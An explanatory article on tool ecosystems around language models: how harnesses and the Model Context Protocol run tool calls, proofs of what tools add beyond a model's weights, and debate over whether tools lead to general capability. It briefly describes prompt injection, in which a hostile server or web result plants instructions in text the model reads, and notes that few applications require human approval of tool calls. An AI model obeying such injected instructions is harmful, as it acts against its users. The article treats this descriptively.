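# Plug-ins and Tool Ecosystems Around a Core AI Model

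## The core model and the parts that can be attached to it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces further text, one short unit (a token) at a time. Training sets the network's numerical parameters, called weights. On its own, a trained network can only turn input into output. It cannot look up today's air fares or change a calendar entry. At best, it can give the user a list of steps to carry out by hand. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for AI agent software, describes the result as an added layer of coordination and checking that takes up the user's time. Since 2023, the large AI companies have connected their models to software that can carry out these steps, including search engines, code interpreters, databases and booking services.

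People disagree about how AI systems will gain general capability, meaning competent performance across a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. Some expect it to come from more and better attachments, while others think training has to put it into the network. People also disagree about whether only the model's developer should make attachments or outside developers should too. Both disputes depend on where the model ends and its attachments begin.

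The core model is the trained network without any outside software attached. A tool is a program or service outside the core model that the model can call and whose result becomes part of the model's input. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool more strictly as "a function interface to a computer program that runs externally to the LM", where the language model (LM) generates the call and its arguments. The paper sorts tools by what they do. Perception tools, such as a clock or a fare search, bring in information. Action tools change something in the world, such as a calendar. Computation tools, such as a calculator, work something out. Many tools do more than one of these. For example, a search engine computes which documents match a query and also fetches them from the web.

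A tool call is structured text or code that the model writes to request that a tool run. The model only produces characters, so another program, the harness, has to recognise the call and act on it. The harness runs the model in a loop, passes it tools and manages its context (the text that the model receives as input). Many papers call it a "scaffold". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the pair of model and harness, A = ⟨M, H⟩, and splits H into six parts: an interface for observations, a context manager, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance. Under this definition, even a highly capable model is not an agent without a harness.

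A plug-in is a package that a user adds to an AI product. It can contain several tools, written instructions for the model and elements of a user interface. The user installs the plug-in as a whole, and the model calls the individual tools in it. An airline's plug-in might contain a fare search, a booking function, a page on baggage rules and a seat map. A protocol is an agreed set of message formats and rules, not software that runs. The main one in this field is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard published in November 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. "Tool ecosystem" is the broadest of these terms and covers the tools, their makers, and the directories and rules through which the tools reach users. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) counts 124,267 distinct projects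 across 17 directories in the public MCP part of the ecosystem.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a user types a request to find a flight from New York to Barcelona on 15 June 2027, returning on 22 June, and add the trip to the calendar. This example adapts one in *Understanding MCP servers*, a Model Context Protocol guide for developers.

Before the model runs, the harness collects descriptions of the available tools. The description of the flight search contains its name, `searchFlights`, a short phrase on what it does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs it accepts. This tool requires an origin, a destination and a date. The harness places the descriptions in the context with the user's request. The model's weights do not change. Training has taught the model how to use tool descriptions in general, and each description supplies the details of a specific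 tool. The descriptions of five or ten tools all fit in the context. Wang and colleagues report that when there are hundreds, developers often add a retrieval step that shortlists the relevant ones first.

The model then generates a call in place of an ordinary answer. Developers train their models on call formats of their own, and the harness translates the output into the form that the tool's server expects. In MCP the message looks like this, leaving out some compulsory metadata about the protocol version and the application:

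```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "searchFlights",
    "arguments": {
      "origin": "New York",
      "destination": "Barcelona",
      "date": "2027-06-15"
    }
  }
}
```

The harness sends the message to the server that hosts the flight search. The server queries the airlines and returns a list of flights as text, sometimes with a second copy as structured data. The harness adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer context. In an early design that Wang and colleagues describe, the result replaced the call inside the model's sentence, so that "It is" followed by a weather call became "It is sunny". With the flights now in its input, the model generates another call:

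```json
{
  "name": "createCalendarEvent",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Barcelona trip",
    "startDate": "2027-06-15",
    "endDate": "2027-06-22"
  }
}
```

The calendar service makes the entry and returns a confirmation, which the harness adds to the context as before. The model then runs again and writes ordinary prose for the user with no call, which ends the loop. Throughout, the model produced only text, and other software acted on that text at the airline and in the calendar.

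Calls can also fail, and the Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the message names a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which a model is unlikely to recover from. If the message is well formed but the departure date is in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and a sentence explaining that the date must be in the future. The harness should pass that sentence to the model, which can then correct the call.

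The harness is also where a person can approve tool calls. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it does not require applications to provide this. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, classified 1,723 applications from the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 90.8% log at least part of what happens when a tool runs, while only 37.2% wait for approval before it runs. For example, NextChat sends the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it, while ChatMCP first shows a dialog that the user has to answer. The sample consists of public repositories with at least ten stars, so the figures may not apply to closed commercial products.

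### How MCP divides the work

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the AI application that the user opens, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It contains the harness, holds the conversation, decides which connections to permit and enforces the rules on consent. A server is a program that offers an outside service's functions in MCP's format, and it can run on the user's machine or across the internet. A client is a connector inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host that uses a travel server and a calendar server runs two clients.

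Under this arrangement, the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only what the host sends it. The travel server gets a route and a date but has no access to the calendar server or the user's other messages. Information can still pass between the servers, but only through the host, for instance when the model copies a flight time from the travel server's result into the arguments of a call to the calendar server. A hostile server can use the same channel for prompt injection, putting instructions into text that the model will process.

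Since July 2026 the protocol has been stateless, meaning that each request carries all the information needed to handle it. Earlier versions opened with a handshake and kept a session alive. A server that needs to track something across calls, such as a half-finished booking, now returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The maintainers judge this better than hidden session state because the identifier is visible to the model (release announcement, Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server needs an answer from the user during a call, such as consent to a payment, it returns a request for input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.

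Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts, which differ in what triggers them. The model's output determines when a tool such as `searchFlights` runs. Resources are data that the application fetches and adds to the context, such as the user's calendar for June or a file of past itineraries. Prompts are templates that the user picks, often from a menu. A travel server might offer one named "Plan a vacation" with blanks for the destination and the budget.

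The definition of a tool depends on the same distinction. When the application looks up documents and adds them to the context before the model has produced anything, the model benefits from outside data without making a tool call. Wang and colleagues apply their own definition loosely here, allowing that such retrieval systems can count as using a retriever tool.

Google runs an MCP server for Google Calendar that offers toolsets, which are groups of tools for a particular kind of task. According to Google's *MCP Reference*, the tools are grouped this way because an agent can perform better when it has fewer of them to choose from. An MCP server can also supply parts of a user interface. Under MCP Apps, an official extension described in Model Context Protocol (2026), a server provides interactive web pages that the host displays in an isolated frame. A server with tools, prompts and an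 interface of this kind becomes a plug-in once it is packaged and users have a way to install it.

A shared protocol reduces the number of integrations developers have to write. If each pair needs its own connecting code, linking five AI applications to 40 services takes 5 × 40 = 200 integrations. With a shared protocol, each application implements the client side once and each service implements the server side once, which makes 5 + 40 = 45 implementations. Adding another service then takes one more implementation instead of five, and adding another application takes one instead of 40. MCP's designers took some of their inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, according to the Model Context Protocol specification. That earlier standard did the same for code editors and programming languages.

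A protocol reduces the work of integration only if there are several applications. A company with a single application and 40 services would write 40 integrations without a protocol and 41 pieces with one, so a developer who means to keep its product closed has little to gain from this reduction. The count also assumes that every integration takes the same amount of work and needs no more once written. In practice, the protocol does not cover a good deal of the work. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of the applications in their sample keep their list of servers in a file, but that the file has no common name. The maintainers of MCP report that authorization takes up most of the time that implementers spend on integration.

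### Where capability lies, and who builds the outside parts

In any product with tools, some of what the user gets comes from the model's weights and some from outside them. A rough way to tell which is which is to remove a part and see what the product can no longer do. Without the flight search, the model in the example can still turn "the middle of June" into dates, match a return leg to an outbound one and write a message to the user's colleagues, but it cannot supply a fare. The flight search still works without a capable core, but nothing connects it to the user's sentence or to the calendar.

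Tools can also be classified by who builds them. A first-party tool comes from the core model's developer, and a third-party tool comes from anyone else. The same tool can be both, because the label depends on which model uses it. For example, Google's calendar server is first-party when Google's Gemini models call it and third-party when Claude does.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, and the industry has produced all of them.

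| | Only the developer builds the outside parts | Outside developers can attach theirs |
|---|---|---|
| The product rests mainly on the core model | OpenAI's deep research at its launch, February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude with MCP servers, 2026 |
| The product rests mainly on what the tools add | Google's Bard with extensions at their launch, September 2023 | OpenAI's ChatGPT with plug-ins, March 2023 |

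In September 2023, Google gave Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, access to Gmail, Google Docs, Google Maps, YouTube and Google's flight and hotel search. These extensions supplied live information that training could not have put into the model's weights. Google owned all of them, so a developer can commit to tools without letting other companies supply them. ChatGPT's plug-ins, released the same year, also provided live information, but travel companies such as Expedia and Kayak supplied the flight searches.

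OpenAI's deep research, a feature that writes long reports from web sources, belongs in the other row. OpenAI built it by training a version of its o3 model on browsing and reasoning tasks. The search skill was in the model's weights, and the browser and code interpreter were OpenAI's own. A company can also train a strong core model and still open it to outside tools. Anthropic trains its models for long and difficult tasks, and it published MCP, the standard that others use to connect to them. In Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, the design company Figma describes customers using Figma's MCP server to bring generated work into its design software.

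The difference between the rows is a matter of degree, and some products could reasonably be placed in either. For example, Claude with Figma's server does things that Claude alone cannot. The columns are easier to settle, because a developer either lets outside tools connect or doesn't. A product can change column without any change to its model, as deep research did in mid-2025, when OpenAI began to let subscribers connect it to outside MCP servers.

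### Hard cases

A code interpreter that the developer trained the model to use is still a tool, although it can look like part of the model. Guo and colleagues describe a broad trend in which developers train planning, tool use and error recovery into the parameters by having the model practise in interactive environments. This training makes the model much better at writing code that the interpreter can run and at correcting code that fails. That skill is in the weights, but the code still runs in the interpreter, which remains separate from the model. If someone disconnects the interpreter, the model can write the same program but cannot run it, and has to predict the output itself.

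What counts as a tool can also depend on what the model starts with. Wang and colleagues point out that for a model that solves problems by writing programs, "tool" may refer to the programming language's built-in functions, external libraries, or functions written for the task at hand. A comparison "with and without tools" therefore means little unless the researchers state what the model had to begin with.

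A file of written instructions differs from a tool in that it takes no input and returns no output. For example, a company's page stating that staff fly economy and avoid overnight connections enters the context as text and changes the model's later calls. Such a page is a natural component of a plug-in, and an MCP prompt is nearly the same thing. The boundary is harder to draw when a page is combined with a tool. If the model calls a file reader to open the page, the reader is a tool and the page is its result. If the page comes with a script for checking fares against the company's limit, the script is a tool as soon as the model can call it. The instructions add knowledge from outside the weights, but they have an effect only to the extent that the core model can follow them.

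A second model is the hardest component to classify. Wang and colleagues allow anything behind a tool's interface, including a neural network, and their examples of tools include translation and question-answering models. Guo and colleagues instead let M stand for a set of models, {M₁, …, Mₖ}, which would make the second model part of M rather than a tool. The two accounts are compatible if the classification depends on which component calls the second model. When the core model calls a translation model and receives a translation back, the translation model is a tool. When the harness sends easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one, neither model calls the other, so both are core models in one harness.

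In either arrangement, the phrase "in the weights" becomes ambiguous, because a skill can be outside one model's weights but inside another's. A claim that tools supplied some capability is weaker when the tool was itself a large general model, because the capability still came from training, just in a different network. It is still clear who built the tool, so a second model from another company counts as a third-party tool. That company may well sell a rival to the product that calls its model.

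## What a tool adds that a model's weights cannot supply

Disconnecting a tool shows what one product loses without it, but not whether a larger or better-trained core model could have managed on its own. Several groups of researchers have tried to answer that question with proofs that compare a system that has a tool with one that lacks it. Their conclusions differ, partly because they measure different things: the chance of a correct answer, the tokens used to produce it, the parameters needed to store a body of facts, or the working memory that changes while a model runs.

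### Answers that a model can only guess

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) studies a model that can run Python code while it works on a problem. A trajectory is everything in one attempt, including tool calls and their results. The model's support is the set of trajectories that it produces with a probability above zero, or supp(p) = {y : p(y|x) > 0} for a prompt x. This set includes trajectories with a probability as low as one in a trillion, so the paper also defines the empirical support, supp_ε(p), which contains only trajectories with a probability of at least ε, a threshold that the researcher picks.

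The definitions come from Fang Wu and colleagues, who used them to describe a limit on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Wu and colleagues proved that when the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer, training cannot add trajectories to the support, only change the probabilities of those already in it.

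A tool can get around this limit. Lin and Xu prove that, for some threshold ε and some family of problems, the text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of that of the model with the tool. The model with the tool can write anything the text-only model can, by never calling the tool. To show that it can also reach a trajectory the text-only model cannot, the proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. Reasoning about the input doesn't help to find the string, so a model without the box guesses an m-bit string correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

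A 20-bit answer has 1,048,576 possible values. If a model with the box makes the right call and completes the solution in half of its attempts, the same model without the box succeeds with probability 0.5 × 2⁻²⁰, about one in two million. A threshold of ε = 0.001 lies between these two probabilities, so the correct trajectory is in the empirical support of the model with the box but not in that of the model without it. Even in 256 attempts, the model without the box has only about a 0.01% chance of getting the answer at least once.

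The result depends on the threshold. A probability of 2⁻²⁰ is tiny but not zero, so the correct trajectory remains in the text-only model's plain support. The paper also claims that the plain support strictly expands, but that does not follow from this proof.

The tool must also hold something that the model neither knows nor can work out. Lin and Xu describe the random oracle as an idealised version of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. But the SHA-256 algorithm is public, and a model that has learned it could in principle carry out the steps in text. Today's air fare fits the proof better, because the model cannot calculate it from its weights. In an appendix, they extend the argument informally to search engines and databases. The less predictable the tool's reply, the less likely the model is to guess it, and the tool need not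 give the same reply every time.

### Computations too long to write out

A model can have learned an algorithm and still run out of tokens before it finishes carrying it out. Lin and Xu therefore count all the tokens in a trajectory: the prompt, the model's text, and the tool's inputs and outputs. They treat all trajectories that implement the same core algorithm as one strategy. A strategy belongs to the feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one trajectory for it that uses no more than B tokens.

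Their main example is a loop that checks every number up to ten million. In Python this takes a few dozen tokens, and raising the limit from ten thousand to ten million adds only a few digits. In text, the model has to go through the numbers one at a time, which takes 100 million tokens at ten tokens per number. In their experiments they capped each response at 16,384 tokens, enough for 1,638 numbers at that rate.

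According to the second theorem, the model with the tool has a strictly larger feasible support. As printed, the theorem requires a single problem size that works for every token budget, which cannot be right. If the size were fixed at ten million, a budget of 200 million tokens would let the text-only model finish the loop. In the proof, the size depends on the budget, and the theorem should be worded the same way. For every budget B, there is a problem size n_B from which the text version no longer fits. A longer context window raises this limit but does not remove it. At ten tokens per number, n_B is 1,639 for a budget of 16,384 tokens and 100,001 for a budget of a million.

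The theorem rules out certain strategies, but a model may still reach the answer by another one. Adding up the whole numbers from one to ten million with a loop in text would be hopeless, but a model that can apply the formula n(n + 1)/2 gets 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. This is a different strategy by the paper's definitions. A better core model will be able to use more of these shortcuts, so the practical value of the interpreter depends on how many problems have none.

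The input can also use up the budget. In another of the paper's examples, one call to a numerical library solves a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. But the matrix of coefficients has a million entries. If they are in the prompt, both models have to process them, and the saving is much smaller. The call uses little of the budget only if the data can reach the interpreter another way, such as in a file.

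### A test on competition mathematics

To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter available. They then gave it 512 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, choosing the hardest ones whose answers a program could check reliably. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

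With one attempt per problem, the model with the interpreter solved 51.3% and the text-only model 35.9%. With 256 attempts, the figures were 82.0% and 68.4%. At 256 attempts, the interpreter model solved about 79 problems that the text-only model missed (15.4% of the 512) and missed about nine that the text-only model solved (1.8%). Those nine misses could be due to sampling luck, or they could be a real loss, because a model that has learned to use code may produce some of its old text solutions less often, even though it can still write them.

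One of the solutions shows how the model and the tool divide the work. The problem asks how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, allow a certain polygon with m sides of one length and n of another to fit inside a given circle. The model first reasoned in text to reduce the geometry to one equation in m, n and an unknown x. It then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution and printed 940. The model could derive the equation from its weights, but the 10,000 tests would not have fitted in its response.

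Problems like this suit a computer, but the interpreter also helped on more abstract ones. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each problem from 1 (impossible to settle by computation) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it). On problems that scored 2.5 or lower, the model with the interpreter led by about nine points at k = 256.

The model with the interpreter had also gone through reinforcement learning, while the text-only model in the pass@k comparison was plain Qwen3-8B. The 15.4% therefore combines the effects of the tool and the training. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model by reinforcement learning, but they report only its accuracy during training and its average score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

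The tool-using model's lead over plain Qwen3-8B could come from its training rather than the tool, especially at k = 1 (a single attempt), because reinforcement learning on text alone often improves a model's first attempt. At k = 256 there is some reason to credit the tool. Yang Yue and colleagues found that text-only models trained this way fall behind their own starting models as k grows. If Qwen3-8B behaves the same way, the plain model was harder to beat at 256 attempts than a text-only model with the same training would have been. It is less clear that the tool explains the lead on abstract problems, where an interpreter helps less and practice on 10,000 problems could account for more of the gain. A pass@256 score for a text-only model with the same training would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report one.

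### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

Lookup tools allow a more exact comparison because facts can be counted. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as Kenny McRoy, birth date, 19 May 1998. They ask how many parameters a model needs to recall every fact in a collection, whatever the values are.

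The lower bound comes from counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. Each different collection of facts needs its own setting, so there must be at least as many settings as possible collections. Write |N| for the number of names and |Vₐ| for the number of values that attribute a can take. Taking logarithms then gives

P ≥ (|N| / b) × Σₐ log₂|Vₐ|

In the paper's data, each person has a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). The base-2 logarithms of these counts add up to about 31.2 bits per person, or 7.8 bits per fact, so a billion facts about 250 million people take 7.8 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found in experiments that language models hold only about two bits of knowledge per parameter, although developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. At two bits per parameter, a billion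 facts occupy 3.9 billion parameters. A model with eight billion parameters would be full at about two billion facts, with no room left for grammar or arithmetic.

The bound is a worst case because it assumes that any combination of values can occur, but real facts tend to follow patterns. When Houliston and colleagues generated data in which members of a family tended to share a birthplace, an address and an occupation, models needed fewer parameters to learn it. The bound also treats all facts alike, whereas trained models recall common ones better. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of the references. Accuracy rose with the amount of published work on the topic and, in 16 models of known size from four families, with the number of parameters. In those 16 models, the two factors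 together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can recall any number of facts with at most eight layers if it can query a database. Its parameter count grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on the number of names or values.

The proof is a design for such a network. Given "When was Kenny McRoy born?", the early layers record each word's position and compare the opening with known question templates. "When was" matches the template for birth dates and sets a marker. After the question mark, the marker determines the first part of the query, `FIND birth_date FOR`. Later layers find where the name begins and ends and copy it from the question, and a final layer closes the query. The database returns the date, and a similar copying mechanism puts it into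 the answer.

This network stores nothing about McRoy, so it works equally well for a person added to the database tomorrow. The construction assumes that every attribute has its own opening phrase, that no such phrase contains another, and that questions stay below a maximum length. The values in the example still take up about a gigabyte, but on a disk instead of in the weights.

The researchers tested both halves of the theory on very small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters. Models that had to memorise needed about 8.1 more parameters for each additional fact, or slightly less than one bit per parameter. For models with a database, the number of parameters needed also rose at first, but levelled off at about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, these models memorised the answers despite having the database, and did badly when given a new one. With more, they wrote queries that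 also worked on databases they had never seen.

A second set of experiments taught up to 50,000 new facts to six existing models with up to eight billion parameters. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, and the small models lost the most. Learning to query a database left the scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps. Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage partly to limited capacity. That seems unlikely for the largest model, because its eight billion parameters can hold about 16 billion bits and the 50,000 facts take up only 390,000. Repeated training on one narrow set of facts probably did more harm. Querying does require extra tokens and a database call for each answer.

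The conference version of the paper has a broader title, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, but its abstract limits the comparison to factual recall. The result therefore does not show that skills are better placed in tools than in weights.

### Tools that a model can absorb

Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion for a large class of tools. They prove that giving such a model a tool that is itself finite adds almost nothing to what it can compute. A recurrent model reads its input one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a state of fixed size. A state of B bits can take at most 2^B values, so the model is a finite-state machine.

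A tool is finite if it has a finite set M of internal states and finite lists of commands and replies. For any model with such a tool, there is a model without it that produces exactly the same output and needs at most ⌈log₂|M|⌉ extra bits of state plus a small constant. The second model's state records a pair (s, m), where s is the state of the original model and m is the state of the tool. Whenever the original would call the tool, the second model looks up the tool's reply and next state in a built-in table. Building in a tool with 1,024 states takes ten more bits, and a tool with a billion states takes about 30.

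The definition has to restrict how a tool processes its input, as well as how much memory it has. Otherwise, a tool with one bit of memory could have that bit set, before the first call, to record whether the program in the user's input will ever stop running. No algorithm can determine this for every program, yet the tool would have only two states. Zubić and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the tool to process the input one symbol at a time, as a finite-state machine does.

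The tool can instead be a tape, an endless row of cells that the model can read, write and move along one cell at a time. With a tape, a small fixed controller can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and therefore compute anything that a program can. The paper shows that one layer of a selective state-space model, a current type of recurrent network, is enough to act as the controller.

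Checking whether two strings of n bits are the same shows what a memory tape adds to a model with a fixed number of states. Without a tape, the model must be in a different state after each possible first string. If two first strings led to the same state, the model would give the same answer for both, even when the second string matched only one of them. So it needs 2ⁿ states, or 1,048,576 for strings of 20 bits. With a tape, one controller works for every length. It marks a bit in the first string, moves to the matching position in the second, compares the two bits and goes back for the next one.

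An exponential number of states takes relatively little memory to represent. Twenty bits are enough for 2²⁰ states, and a model with billions of bits of state could compare very long strings. But a model with any fixed amount of state fails at some length, while one with a tape does not. Zubić and colleagues also note that the tape moves working memory elsewhere without eliminating it. They leave transformers and tools of intermediate power, such as counters and stacks, for later work.

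### Which property of a tool matters

The database in the lookup experiments is a finite tool, so a model can absorb it in principle. This is consistent with the parameter bound, because the two papers count different kinds of memory. Looking up a birth date does not change the database, so the database has a single state, and absorbing it takes hardly any extra working memory however many facts it holds. Its contents go into the built-in table, which Zubić and colleagues leave out of their count of working memory. In a trained network, that table has to be stored in the parameters, which Houliston and colleagues do count, and a billion facts require 3.9 billion of them.

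The random oracle can be treated the same way. If its inputs and outputs both have 20 bits, a complete table of answers takes about 21 million bits, which would fit in about ten million parameters at two bits each. With 256-bit inputs, the table would have 2²⁵⁶ rows, which is finite but too many for anyone to build. The theorem on finite tools is about which computations are possible, whatever the size of the table.

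Whether a tool adds computing power, then, depends on whether it gives the model memory that the model can both read and write and that grows with the task, regardless of the core model's skill. A code interpreter that can save files provides such memory, up to the size of the disk, while a calculator with a fixed number of digits does not. Strictly speaking, a one-gigabyte disk is also finite, and a model could replace it with about eight billion extra bits of state. In practice, what matters is whether the tool's memory is large compared with the task and with the model's own state.

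The theorem does not cover tools that return fresh information. Its finite tools start from the user's input and follow fixed rules, which together determine everything they return. A flight search also depends on live air fares, so it falls outside the theorem even if it has few commands and no memory between calls.

### From what is possible to what a model does

These proofs show that a suitable system exists, but not that training will find it or that a trained model will choose the tool and use it well. They also assume a core that makes no mistakes. Comparing two 20-bit strings on the tape takes about 800 moves. A trained model that got each move right with 99% probability, independently of the others, would get them all right about three times in 10,000. An interpreter avoids most of this risk because one correct call runs the whole loop, but the model still has to write that call.

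Models with tools often use them badly. Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, report that models call tools too rarely or too often and overthink the results. Choosing among hundreds of tools is another source of error. The model that Lin and Xu trained tended to reason in text for about 4,000 tokens before running any code. On one hard problem, four of its 16 attempts never used the interpreter.

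The researchers then changed the training to favour earlier calls. On the 2025 AIME, the first call now came after about 1,000 tokens, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the hard problem, all 16 attempts used the interpreter. The model's overall accuracy on the competition did not measurably change.

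## The argument that extensions lead to general capability

Despite these difficulties, many people expect tools to take AI most of the way to general capability. Their reasoning runs through several years of papers and essays, few of which state all of it. In full, it has four premises:

1. What matters is what the whole system can do, wherever in the system the ability comes from.
2. For most tasks, a suitable tool exists or somebody can make one.
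3. The core model can choose tools, combine them and correct errors along the way.
4. Adding a tool does not make the system worse at what it could already do.

If all four hold, a competent core model with enough tools becomes generally capable.

### Who has made the argument

Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) set out an early version of this argument in *MRKL Systems*. They worked at AI21 Labs, whose large language model could add two-digit numbers but gave nonsensical answers to four-digit sums. They proposed surrounding such a model with "experts", such as calculators, currency converters, databases and smaller language models. A small neural network called the router sends each request to the expert that fits best, or to the large model if none does. Developers can add experts at any time, and the researchers guarantee that new ones will not compromise the existing ones.

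By 2024 this kind of design was known as a compound AI system. According to Prasad's *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), Matei Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley observed that the best results in AI increasingly come from systems that combine several models, retrievers and tools. But the best result on one task doesn't show competence on all tasks, and some compound systems aim only to save money. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes an object-detection system that came within 3.3 percentage points of a single large model at 71% lower cost, and a question-answering system that kept 97% of a single model's accuracy at 27% lower cost. Across the paper's case studies, the choice of models affected performance more than anything else.

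*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by NVIDIA researchers, also focuses mainly on cost. It recommends building "Lego-like" agents from small specialised models, generally with fewer than ten billion parameters, because most of what agents do is narrow and repetitive. A model with seven billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper keeps a large model available for open conversation and general reasoning, so it does not argue that combining small models produces general capability.

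*Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be a society of specialised modules under a central program that weighs their outputs by the rules of probability. One of its main examples is AlphaFold, which is extremely good at one task, predicting the structures of proteins. That makes it better evidence for specialisation than for generality.

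In 2026 some writers announced that general capability had arrived. *2026*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, calls agents that can work alone for long periods "functionally AGI" and credits both reinforcement learning and well-designed harnesses, but concedes that these agents still hallucinate and lose track of what they are doing. Miessler (2026), in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, gives more of the credit to the extensions. He defines AGI as a system that can replace an average knowledge worker, and says he is 85% sure that it came with Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that lets people assign work to Claude in the office chat program Slack. His evidence is the product's documentation, a company webinar and an imagined case in which a manager replaces an employee with a single prompt, none of which tests whether the product can do the job.

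### Whether to judge the whole system

The first premise is partly about measurement. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that a benchmark score does not reflect the weights alone when a redesigned interface changes what the same kind of model can do.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that an ability that depends on outside parts can still belong to the system. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while another visitor would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what biological memory does for other people.

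"The Extended Mind" also sets conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind: he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts what he reads there. A file of notes that the harness loads into every session meets these conditions fairly well. Web search does not meet the condition of trust, because a model that trusted every result would be an easy target for prompt injection.

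Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are more sceptical of outside memory. They scored models on ten abilities that psychologists measure in people. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. The researchers describe search tools and very long contexts as "capability contortions" that hide such gaps. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly writes that current models use external retrieval "to fake persistence".

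Otto's notebook is a good answer to the objection that the memory is outside the weights, but Hendrycks and colleagues also object that these substitutes do a worse job. Long contexts take a lot of compute and do not scale to work that builds up over weeks, and a search returns facts without the experience a person gains in a job. Clark and Chalmers would have to take this seriously, because their argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto. One way to settle this would be to give a system the same job for a month and measure whether it improves.

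François Chollet's objection applies even to a system with excellent memory. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Benchmarks measure skill, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that, on Chollet's view, enough training data can increase a system's skill without giving it any general reasoning ability. Tools can do the same. A language model connected to a chess engine plays superb chess, but the model has learned nothing and is no better prepared for another board game.

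Chollet's definition can still apply to a whole system. If a system reads the description of an unfamiliar tool and uses it correctly the first time, it has acquired a skill very efficiently. Steven Byrnes's definition of AGI, which a commenter quotes in the online discussion *agi is here*, also covers the whole system, including any robots it operates. Under this definition, the system must be able to learn new skills and use unfamiliar robots after very little practice. According to the quoted passage, no such system exists yet.

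The first premise is therefore reasonable if the test includes tasks that nobody chose tools for in advance. Otherwise, a developer could make a system look general by attaching a tool for every task in the test.

### Whether there is a tool for most tasks

Tang and colleagues extracted 1,328,233 tool definitions from the source code of public MCP projects and sorted them into 58,915 capabilities. About 85% of the tools serve fields other than software development, such as finance, media and health care. Some capabilities have many tools (18 can send an email through Gmail), but nearly a quarter depend on just one. The researchers read the code without running it, so their count may include tools that do not work.

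A count of tools also doesn't show how many tasks have none. Some tasks lack a tool because software can't reach the data, as when a company keeps its records on paper or doesn't let outside software into its database. Others lack one because nobody can write down the procedure, such as how to judge whether an apology will sound sincere to a particular customer. A tool that did this well would probably be another language model.

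A common reply is that a model that can write code can make its own tools. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) offers some evidence for this and also shows where it stops working. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one of their harnesses, CodeAct, the input stays in a separate programming environment and the model writes programs to process it. On a task that involves following connections through a graph, the model learned to write short programs that worked on both the short and the longer versions.

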